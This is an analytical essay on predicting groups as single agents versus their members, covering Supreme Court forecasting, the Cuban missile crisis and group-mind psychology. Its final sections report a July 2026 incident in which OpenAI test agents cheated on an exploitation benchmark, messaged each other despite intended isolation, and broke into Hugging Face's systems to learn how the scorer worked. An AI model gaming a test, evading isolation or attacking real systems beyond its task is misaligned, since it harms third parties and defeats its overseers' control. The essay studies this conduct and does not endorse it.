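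Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004) did this in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* for every case argued in the term that began in October 2002, and they recorded their predictions before the arguments. Their statistical model used classification trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. The trees used six facts about each case: the lower court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing made a constitutional claim. The model also used the predicted votes of some justices to predict the votes of others, so it included some influence between members. The study compared the model's predictions with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, each of whom predicted only cases in their own field.

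The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59.1%, although both got about two-thirds of the individual votes right. Polling the experts on each case and taking the majority raised their score to 66%, still well below the model's. The experts did best with the justices at the ideological extremes and had trouble with those in the centre. Those errors matter in close cases. If five justices vote to reverse and four to affirm, a forecaster who misjudges two of the five gets seven of the nine votes right but the outcome wrong.

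Ruger and colleagues' model had to be fitted to one set of justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, wanted one that would work for any period. Their data covered about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015, and they predicted each term with a model trained only on earlier terms. They used a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees grown from random parts of the data. Its inputs were facts about the case and each justice's record, such as how often the justice had voted to reverse or dissented. The model predicted a reversal when it predicted more votes to reverse than to affirm.

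The model predicted 71.9% of votes and 70.2% of cases correctly. The most demanding baseline, which guessed whichever outcome had been more common over the previous ten terms, got 66.2% of votes and 67.5% of cases right. The researchers chose ten terms because that length worked nearly best in hindsight, which made the baseline harder to beat. Even so, a lead of 2.7 points on cases is small for a model with roughly 1,500 columns of data on each vote. The lead also shrank after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, both against this baseline and against the simpler rule of always guessing "reverse".

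Newer models make predictions from case documents. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on the briefs, lower-court decisions and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He then tested it and the older methods on cases from the 2024 term.

| Method, 2024 term | Votes right (%) | Cases right (%) |
|---|---|---|
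| Always "reverse" | 65 | 73 |
| Method of Ruger and colleagues | 68 | 72 |
| Method of Katz and colleagues | 68 | 75 |
| People on the prediction site FantasySCOTUS | 81 | 76 |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74 | 82 |

The older methods predict cases about as well as always guessing "reverse". When Stiglitz limited the method of Katz and colleagues to facts available at the time of argument, its accuracy fell to 73%, the same as that rule's. His own model is nine points more accurate than the rule, but the Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the lead amounts to about five cases. FantasySCOTUS players had other advantages, since they could read commentary and change their predictions until the day of the decision.

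Stiglitz also scored his model's probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. His model scored 0.17, and he compared it with 0.35 for a rule that gives every vote a 100% chance of being to reverse. That is a weak comparison, because about a third of votes are to affirm. A rule that gives each vote a 65% chance of being to reverse scores 0.23, so the model still does better, but by much less.

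Josh Blackman, who built the random forest with Katz and Bommarito, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that an AI agent can now predict a case far more accurately than their algorithm did, though he gave no figures. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, were less impressed after testing the off-the-shelf models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. The models' accuracy on individual justices came largely from following the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than from analysing the case. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

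The chatbots seem to have had a fair idea of each justice's politics but still failed to predict what the nine did together. We could add a rule that the justices look for a narrow ground when they would otherwise split, or describe the Court as one agent that avoids broad rulings when it can. Scoring both approaches' predictions for a later term would show whether either helps.

### The Court as one actor

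All of these models except the simple baselines predict the Court's decisions by way of the individual justices. "Always reverse" is a very simple description of the Court as one actor. The Court chooses its cases and seldom spends time on a decision it thinks is correct, so if its goal is to fix lower courts' mistakes, we should expect it to reverse most of the decisions it reviews. The justices' individual votes explain the reversals equally well, because four justices must vote to accept a case, and justices tend to vote to hear cases whose outcomes they want to overturn.

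Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, came closer to a serious one-actor model. They predicted whether the party that appealed would win, without predicting any votes on the way. Their method builds decision trees one after another, each concentrating on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. On cases from 2005 to 2015 it was right 74.04% of the time, while guessing that the appealing party always wins was right 67.98% of the time. That is about five more cases in a term of 80. (The researchers say seven, but 6.06% of 80 is 4.8.)

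This model treats the Court as one actor only in its output. Its inputs include 55 variables drawn from what the justices said at oral argument, and most of its accuracy comes from these. With the arguments alone, the model got 72.5% of cases right. With only the facts of the case, it got 60.6%, which is worse than the baseline. The researchers also gave it an advantage by shuffling cases from all years into training and test sets, so it could learn from other cases in the same term. Stiglitz avoided this because cases in one term often share influences, such as the public mood, that a real forecaster wouldn't yet know about.

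Kaufman and colleagues also ran {Marshall}+, an earlier vote-by-vote model by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, on the data they used for their own model. Their own model did better at every margin of decision, from 5–4 to 9–0. But the two models also use different learning methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the outcome without first predicting each vote.

{Marshall}+ got 72% of the unanimous cases right in Kaufman and colleagues' comparison. Suppose a model gets each vote right 72% of the time, and its mistakes about different justices are independent. In a 9–0 case it would get at least five votes right, and so the correct outcome, 92% of the time. {Marshall}+ did much worse than that, so it probably tended to get most of the justices' votes wrong in the same cases.

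If so, such models mainly lack information about the case, not the justices. In a unanimous case, a one-actor model with that information would do as well as nine separate models. Individual justices matter more when the Court splits, although even then a forecaster may not need to model all nine. Legalytics, a newsletter on court data, describes cases in the 2025 term where the justices' questions revealed the winner but not which justices would form the majority. In such a case, a forecaster could predict the Court's decision correctly but get several justices' votes wrong.

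A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same documents and the same training terms. The model that treats the Court as one agent would estimate the probability that it reverses. The model of the individual justices would estimate probabilities for the nine votes, including the chance that justices err or agree together, and use them to predict the Court's decision. The model with the lower log loss on later terms would be the better predictor.

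The most interesting terms to compare would be those after a justice leaves. A one-actor model trained on the Court's record would predict that the Court will carry on much as before, as it might if Pettit is right about steady attitudes. A component model replaces one vote, and it may predict quite different decisions if the new justice takes the middle position. Katz and colleagues evidently expected membership to matter, since their program replaced its random forest with a new one whenever the set of justices changed.

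### When nobody publishes the votes

Courts don't have to reveal their members' individual views. The European Court of Justice issues a single judgment without dissents. American courts sometimes issue unsigned opinions, and researchers have used AI to guess who wrote them, but this works only because most opinions are signed. Stiglitz suggests that courts could use these practices deliberately to make themselves harder to forecast. Someone predicting the European court's decisions from its members would have to infer the judges' views from rulings that never mention them, and would probably do better to start from the court's own case law.

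Companies are usually more like the European court than the American one, because outsiders can read a company's accounts, contracts and announcements but not how each director voted or what she said before the vote. Describing a company as one agent therefore takes less measurement, as it does for a swarm, and an outsider may have no model of its parts to compare it with. The Supreme Court results don't carry over to companies, because every vote-by-vote model depends on years of published votes.

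When one founder controls most of a company's votes, though, a model of that founder may predict the company as well as a model of the whole board. The middle judge plays the same role in a court whose judges can be ordered along a single scale. Changes of chief executive are also public, so we can make one set of predictions from the company's past conduct and another from what the new chief did in earlier jobs, and see which is closer a year later.

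## States treated as single actors

Outsiders usually know as little about how a foreign government makes decisions as they do about how a company's board does. Diplomats and journalists write that Moscow wants something or that Washington fears it, and much of international relations theory describes states the same way. Historians can check some of these descriptions because many governments open their records after a few decades. The Cuban missile crisis is one of the cases they have studied most closely. In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

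### Three accounts of one crisis

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors makes government policy, rather than one rational decision-maker. To show the difference, he explained Kennedy's choice of a blockade separately with each of three models.

In Model I, "rational policy", the analyst describes the state as a single agent. The analyst asks what problem the state faced, what it valued and what it could do, then looks for the option that served it best. Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba without a war. A protest would have left them there, and an air strike or an invasion would have killed Soviet soldiers. A blockade used some force but left the next move to Khrushchev.

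In Model II, "organisation process", leaders can choose only among things their organisations know how to do. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a small, precise air strike on the missiles, but the Air Force had prepared a much larger attack, with hundreds of sorties, and its generals could not promise that it would destroy every missile. The blockade looked better partly for that reason. The model also accounts for why Soviet crews sent to build secret missile sites oddly laid them out in the standard pattern and hardly camouflaged them, so that American photo interpreters recognised them.

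In Model III, "bureaucratic politics", policy results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the president's brother Robert Kennedy came to support a blockade, and their side won.

### What the records changed

Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians published transcripts in 1997. That same decade, the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali worked through Soviet records. The new evidence didn't consistently favour any one of the three models.

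The decision to send the missiles looks much like the act of a single agent. Khrushchev conceived the idea in the spring of 1962 and got the Soviet leadership to approve it. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. In his 1971 book, which grew out of his paper, Allison had judged the second motive much more convincing. The Soviet records support both, so Model I was the right kind of explanation, but Allison's use of it was partly wrong about the goal.

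On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers discussed this as an escalation by the Soviet side, but two Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order without Moscow's approval when they couldn't reach their commander. That same day, another U-2 on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy knew it was an accident because it had happened inside his own government. Model II accounts for both incidents, and it would be wrong to describe either as a move by one state against the other.

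But Kennedy's advisers also made the opposite mistake, attributing one man's decision to a struggle between factions. On 26 October Khrushchev had offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next morning added the condition that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. Several advisers guessed that hard-liners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev. According to the Soviet records, he had changed his own mind, because he no longer expected an immediate invasion and thought he could get more.

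Some evidence for the component models also turned out to be wrong. Allison repeated a story that Kennedy had ordered the American missiles out of Turkey well before the crisis and that officials had failed to carry out the order, which would have been a good example of a government not acting as one agent. The surviving documents show only that in August 1962 Kennedy had asked what could be done to remove the missiles.

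Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them need substantial reformulation. Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book in 1999. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

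Allison also used the models to explain an outcome he already knew, without first using them to estimate the probability of a blockade. Model I can fit almost anything if the analyst may pick the state's goal afterwards, as with the two robots whose goal was to make exactly the moves they made. Model III gives the analyst even more freedom, because he can choose the goals and influence of a dozen officials. The records let us check particular claims, such as who ordered the crew to fire, but they don't measure how well each model predicts.

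### Why other governments look more unified than they are

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the Americans' mistake about the U-2 was typical. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, he proposed that decision-makers tend to see other governments' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is.

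One of his examples is the dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, when Germany and the United States were competing for influence in the islands. Both governments wanted to settle it, but their agents in Samoa kept provoking each other. Officials in each capital assumed that the other country's agents were carrying out its policy and that their own were following instructions. They therefore believed that the other government was answering their friendly policy with hostility.

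If we describe Germany as one agent, we have to explain its conciliatory messages and its provocations in the islands by a single aim, most naturally deception. If we instead separate the government in Berlin from its consul on the other side of the world, we don't need a common aim, and we should expect the trouble to ease once Berlin controls the consul. In 1889 Bismarck, the German chancellor, disowned the consul's conduct, and the powers reached a settlement at a conference in Berlin.

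Jervis gave several reasons for the tendency. People are reluctant to admit that their theory doesn't explain an incident, so they fit too many events into one pattern. They also know about the quarrels and muddles within their own government but see only the final policies of other governments. They then construct a rational explanation for those policies, though they know that such an explanation could not account for their own government's.

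Another reason is that a government learns most of what it knows about another from that country's foreign ministry, and tends to take the ministry's view for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to intervene in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had been talking mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority in the Japanese government that favoured doing so. In the 1930s, governments that asked German diplomats about Hitler's plans were often misled, because the diplomats didn't know the plans or didn't sympathise with them.

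This also happens with groups other than states. Jervis cites a study of labour disputes in which each side tended to believe, wrongly, that the other took its orders from a distant headquarters. According to another book he cites, Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined.

Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain these examples, because in the Samoan case both governments also overestimated the discipline of their own agents, whom they presumably knew well. Jervis called his claims hypotheses and supported them with cases. He did not count how often governments make the opposite mistake, as Kennedy's advisers did over Khrushchev's second letter.

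### Triangles, dots and fish

People see intentions and plans even when nothing is hidden from them. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 wrote about living beings, mostly people.

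The researchers told a second group of 36 women to treat the movements as human actions. Of these, 35 described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "quarrelsome" or "bully", and 18 said that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. The researchers then showed 44 others the film backwards, though nobody had designed it to tell a story in that direction. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whose executioner had come to kill him.

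Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres repeated the experiment in 1999, replacing single shapes with clusters of small objects that made the same movements. When the clusters moved purposefully, viewers credited them with as much intention as single objects. Two control conditions used groups without this structured movement.

A shared goal can also make a group's members harder to tell apart. In another experiment, people watched dart shapes that drifted at random. When all the darts pointed at a target, they seemed to be hunting it as a pack, and viewers estimated that there were fewer of them than when every dart pointed 90 degrees away from the target. This held even for viewers who reported not noticing which way the darts pointed.

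Two other psychologists looked for a trade-off between seeing a mind in a group and seeing minds in its members. They asked 24 people to rate 20 groups, including the US Marine Corps, McDonald's and all Facebook users, from 1 to 7 on how much the group had a mind of its own, how much its average member did, and how cohesive the group was. Groups rated higher for a group mind were rated lower for their members' minds (a correlation of −0.60). More cohesive groups were rated higher for a group mind (0.87) and lower for their members' minds (−0.78). In a second study, with 18 people and 20 different groups, the correlation between ratings of group and member minds was −0.71.

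These correlations don't establish that cohesion is the cause, so the researchers varied it. They gave 62 people different descriptions of the same student clubs. For example, some read that the drama club's members all came from one town and shared a house, while others read that they came from around the world and lived all over the city. In a last study, 25 people watched one animation of fish of the same size swimming together and another of assorted fish swimming without coordination.

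| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Mind of the group | Mind of the average member |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive clubs | 4.48 | 5.43 |
| Loose clubs | 3.15 | 6.05 |
| Coordinated fish | 4.72 | 2.52 |
| Uncoordinated fish | 3.36 | 5.16 |

The effect on members is much larger for the fish than for the clubs, perhaps because people know that club members are human and won't rate their minds very low. The samples were small, and the researchers left open whether the trade-off is a mistake. It wouldn't be for a group whose members really do lose their independence, but it would be if viewers inferred one mind from movements that separate members would produce anyway. Simulated fish, for example, follow a dark patch by slowing down and staying close to their neighbours.

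People in these studies also held the members of cohesive groups more responsible for what the group did. If officials judge foreign governments the same way, they will blame a minister for a consul's provocation and the consul for policies he had no part in.

### The case for treating states as one agent

An analyst can apply the single-actor model with only a map, a count of weapons and a list of the state's public actions. For most of the Cold War, American analysts had no reliable account of what Soviet leaders told one another, so a detailed model of the bargaining in Moscow would have consisted largely of guesses. Guesses about factions can be wrong, as they were with the second letter.

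Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known defence of the assumption in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed that states are unitary actors that want, at a minimum, to survive, and he held that we should judge such an assumption by how useful the theory is, not by how realistic the assumption is. He also thought that rivalry makes states behave more alike. No higher authority protects them, so a state that handles its defence badly suffers, and others copy those that do well. On this view, a government may be full of factions and still act much as a single agent would, because its rivals punish it when it doesn't.

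Alexander Wendt went further and argued that states really are agents, because it would be strange for talk of their aims and beliefs to work as well as it does if it were only a fiction. His argument resembles Dennett's about beliefs and Pettit's about groups that stick to their earlier commitments.

Waltz's claim about rivalry suggests that the single-actor model should do best when danger is greatest. The missile crisis gives this mixed support. The shooting and the stray flight happened at the height of the crisis, when both leaders had strong reason to keep control. But both governments then became more unified. Moscow, for example, told its commanders in Cuba not to fire on American reconnaissance planes again. Rivalry may make governments act as one agent mainly after a close call. If so, the model will be least reliable in the first days of a crisis.

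### Forecasting from factions

In the 1980s the Central Intelligence Agency tried a model that treats a government as a set of factions. It used a commercial version, Policon, based on the work of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, and its own version, Factions. Analysts estimated each faction's preferred policy as a point on a scale, its political resources, and how much it cared about the issue.

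Suppose a government has to decide how far to devalue its currency, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each faction's weight is its resources multiplied by how much it cares about the decision.

| Faction | Preferred policy | Resources | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Ruling party | 30 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Army | 70 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Exporters | 80 | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

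The forecast is the position with no more than half the total weight on either side of it. Here that is 30, the ruling party's position, so treating the government as one agent that wants what the party wants would predict equally well. Suppose the army becomes twice as concerned because the exchange rate has begun to affect its weapons purchases. Its weight rises to 60 and the forecast moves to 70, although nobody has changed their mind about the best policy. An analyst who treats the government as one agent would have to say its goal had changed, and would have had no reason to expect the change.

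Stanley Feder of the CIA reported on the trial in *Factions and Policon*, an article from the agency's internal journal that later appeared in a declassified collection. By then the agency had used the model on scores of issues in more than 30 countries. Feder compared the model's forecasts with those in the agency's ordinary written analyses. Both were right about 90% of the time, but the model's forecasts were more specific and got the exact outcome about twice as often.

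A vague forecast is easier to get right than a specific one, and log loss measures how much less informative it is. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes. One forecaster names a single outcome, another names four and treats them as equally likely, and each is right 90% of the time. If each puts 90% probability on the named outcomes and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the others, the average log loss per issue is 0.75 bits for the first forecaster and 2.5 bits for the second.

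Feder's comparison doesn't show whether modeling factions predicts better than modeling a single actor, because the ordinary analyses were not single-actor models. Fewer than 35% of them discussed the political dynamics behind a policy, so many may have treated the state much like a single actor, but he did not score those separately. The faction model also used inputs from expert analysts. Some of its advantage could come from having those experts put numbers on what they knew, which they could also have done for a single actor. A fair test would compare it with a model that uses the same experts' estimates of only the policy that the top leader wants.

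### A false plan and a missed one

Analysts can easily mistake separate acts for a plan because coincidences are common. Suppose a rival state has 40 border posts, and each has a 2% chance on any day of starting an incident without orders. Three or more posts will then do so on the same day about 17 times a year. An analyst who afterwards calculates the chance that those particular three would act that day gets 8 in a million, and may conclude that someone gave an order. The relevant probability is the chance that any three or more posts would act on the same day.

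The rival's government might also have ordered the incidents. Suppose it orders a wave of them on one day in a hundred, and such an order produces three or more incidents 90% of the time. When three or more occur on the same day, the probability that the government ordered them is then about 17%. That is far above the analyst's initial 1%, but coincidence is still about five times as likely.

Governments miss real plans too. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They were tracking large arms shipments to the island, but interpreted them as help for Cuba's defence. Jervis describes a similar failure in April 1940, when Britain and Norway detected German warships heading north. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took their course as confirmation.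 The ships were on their way to invade Norway, but their course would at first have been the same for either purpose, so it was not evidence for one over the other. Jervis advises attending only to data that one of the theories can't explain, and being a little less confident until such data arrive.

He also argued that leaders who overestimate hostility may not serve their own values by correcting the error. Leaders should weigh each mistake by its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. In the border example, treating the incidents as an attack makes sense if missing a real plan would do more than five times as much harm as answering an imaginary one. That is a reason to act on a 17% chance, but not to raise the estimate. An analyst who raises it because a surprise attack would be terrible has counted the harm twice.

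The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. The other government sees the response but not the mistake behind it, and may think the response was planned all along. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers agreed that if a missile site in Cuba shot down a U-2, American planes would destroy the site. When a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy decided to wait. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles.

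## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

A group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An AI agent here means a language model that works on a task by itself for hours or days, issuing commands and reading the results. Within five weeks, outside investigators had nearly all of the agents' messages and reasoning, whereas historians waited decades to learn what American and Soviet officials had said among themselves during the Cuban missile crisis.

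OpenAI had launched the agents to measure how well its models can exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". From 7 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. The test's developers estimate that in about 30 to 40% of the programs the intended flaw doesn't give access to the flag, so many agents had impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for other agents.

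In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An agent with an impossible task started the board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July.

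The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents on the board had soon found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they acted as if the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, though OpenAI ran no such check.

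An AI model read the text that 100 agents wrote while working and classified their reasons for joining during the busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely.

### Two descriptions of the same agents

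The agents on the board could be described as a single swarm that wanted impossible tasks to pass and attacked Hugging Face to find out how. A good deal of evidence fits this description. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents claimed jobs, asked others to hold off and vetoed proposals. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a data set, another agent objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results only others could use.

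One could also describe them as many copies of one model with similar tasks, reading a shared board. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the internal model primarily drove the incident. On this description, each agent works on its own task, reads the board, and does what the model tends to do after reading such messages. This describes the group by its parts but includes their influence on one another, so it is a serious alternative to describing them as a swarm.

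The swarm description comes to mind more easily because people readily see one mind in a coordinated group. The agents also wrote to each other about owners, deadlines and phases, which made the description seem more apt. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to be a phase of some large collective project, but an agent had taken the name from the program in its task. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were.

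The two descriptions make different predictions, at least on their most natural readings:

| | One swarm with one aim | Many copies reading a board |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins the attack? | Whichever agents the swarm needs | Most agents that read about the attack while it is under way and have time left |
| What if someone cuts off the messages? | The agents try to restore contact, and the joint project stalls until they do | Each agent keeps looking for a way to pass its own task, and many find the same tricks separately |
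| What if some agents stop? | Others take over their jobs and the attack continues | Work on the attack falls roughly in line with the number of agents left |

### What happened when messages and agents disappeared

Nobody cut off the messages while leaving the agents running. The closest event was on 6 July, before the attack, when OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board and erased every message on it. New agents started running the next evening, and within a day some of them were leaving messages for one another. They had no messages from the old board, so they could not have been resuming an earlier swarm's plan.

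The copies shared the same training, however. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and that this training overlapped with the period in which an earlier board existed. Training could therefore have given every copy a tendency to look for other agents and leave them notes. On 20 July OpenAI disabled the places where the agents kept their messages, but it also stopped the ExploitGym runs, so we can't tell what the agents would have done without a way to exchange messages.

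At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven agents that their analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day, and messages about Hugging Face fell sharply. This seems to count against the swarm description, but the attack had also found little about the scorer by then, so a single agent with that aim might have lost interest too. On 13 July another agent did become an important coordinator, though its role was clearer in other work than in what remained of the attack.

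The investigators estimated the time of each action, usually to within a minute, so their data could show the number of messages about Hugging Face per running agent before and after 01:30. If that rate stayed the same, the loss of agents would be enough to explain the fall. If it dropped and then recovered as new coordinators appeared, that would be evidence that the group replaces its parts.

On a smaller scale, agents did take over from one another. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the coordinator described above. In another case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering. A teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked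 the teammate. These handovers fit the swarm description well, but we would also expect them from copies of a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, so they don't favour either description by much.

### Which 700 agents?

As an illustration with rounded counts, suppose a model is told only that 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. It assigns each agent a 7/12 probability of joining, so its log loss is 0.78 bits for each agent that joined and 1.26 bits for each that didn't. The total is 1,176 bits, only 24 fewer than recording whether each agent joined, at one bit per agent.

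A swarm-level description might still have predicted the outcome well. If it had given a 90% probability to an attack on Hugging Face, its loss on that event would have been 0.15 bits. The two figures are compatible because the swarm-level description doesn't predict which agents will join.

Some facts about the members improve prediction a lot. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. If the exact number was 480, encoding which of these agents joined takes 249 bits. Of the remaining 667 agents, 220 joined, and encoding which ones takes 610 bits. The total falls by 317 bits to 859, though stating the extra rate takes about ten bits.

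We get this saving whether we describe the copies or the swarm. We could say that each copy on the board had a 90% chance of joining the attack, or that the swarm wanted to attack and each member failed to do its part 10% of the time. The two descriptions predict equally well, as the models of the two robots did until someone held one robot in place.

Facts that matter under only one description would better distinguish the two. If each agent mainly wanted to pass its own task, agents with impossible tasks should have joined more often than those with solvable ones. If the swarm assigned the work, an agent's own task should have mattered less than the jobs that needed doing. The transcripts contain each agent's task, so an investigator with access to them could test this. Only a quarter of the reasons agents gave for joining mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, which slightly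 favours describing the agents as separate copies.

### Shared origin without shared agency

Suppose a hundred copies of a chess program each play a separate game. Nearly all of them will open the same way, so a model that treats the hundred as one player with one plan would predict their opening moves very accurately. But the copies act alike because they run the same code, and no copy responds to another. If someone unplugs one, the other 99 play on as before. Members of a group agent would have to adjust to one another in ways that keep serving the group's goal when circumstances change.

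Several things on the board that look like coordination may instead have had a common origin. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent invented the mailbox again, apparently without having seen the first. The founder of the main board did not know that other agents had started a different one several hours earlier. Agents also understood very terse messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The mistaken idea about the scorer came from a paper the agents had read.

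Such coincidences, like the incidents at the border posts, are easy to mistake for a plan. If each of 1,200 copies has a 1% chance of having a certain idea on a given day, about 12 of them will have it that day without communicating.

The agents did influence one another. Before one agent announced a breakthrough on the morning of 11 July, about 20% of those on the board were taking part in the attack. The share then rose to over 90%. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Members can influence one another in this way, as bees in a swarm do, without the group having a goal of its own.

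The strongest evidence for a shared goal is that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, which copies that cared only about their own scores would not have done. However, the volunteers' reasoning shows that they weighed their own prospects against the benefit to others. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then went ahead after concluding that its own prospects were already close to nothing. Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours until a third agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version of it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its task too high.

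A model in which each copy cares mostly about its own task and somewhat about other agents fits all three cases. It also predicts that the volunteers will be agents with little left to lose. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for members with little budget left, so they seem to have relied on a similar model. To explain the same cases, the swarm description would need a rule about which members the swarm can persuade, and that rule would have to mention the members' own interests.

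Pettit's conditions for a group agent are a harder test, because they concern whether members hold the group to its commitments. The agent that planned to email a stranger dropped the plan when it was vetoed. But another gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Anyone could post under any name, and after a case of mistaken identity some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 of about 1,200 agents had done so. The group had rules of the kind Pettit describes, but its members followed them unevenly, and five days is a short record to judge from.

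### Predicting a group of language models from its members

Researchers can more cleanly study how models influence one another in groups they assemble themselves. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed stronger and weaker language models and tested whose view the group would adopt. Their 24 agents play a naming game with three meaningless five-letter labels. At each step, two agents drawn at random meet, and one of them says a label. The other adds it to its memory of 20 labels and drops the oldest. Eight agents run on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one from the same family. Each model has its own label, which fills its agents' memories at the start.

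In all seven model families, the groups settled most often on the strongest model's label. When groups of 12 larger and 12 smaller models chose between two labels, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time in the four families tested. In groups that mixed three models of about the same size from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, not far from chance.

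They also ran groups in which every agent was a copy of the same model and started with an empty memory. These groups also agreed on a label, but which one depended on luck. The agents' instructions didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreeing, so a group of copies can reach a common position that nobody was trying to reach. Similarly, in July the model's tendencies may have made it likely that the board would converge on some joint project, and one agent's discovery may have made that project Hugging Face.

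Minegishi and colleagues described the mixed groups with an equation. If $x_k$ is the average probability with which the agents say label $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{d\tau} = x_k\left(w_k x_k - \sum_l w_l x_l^2\right)$$

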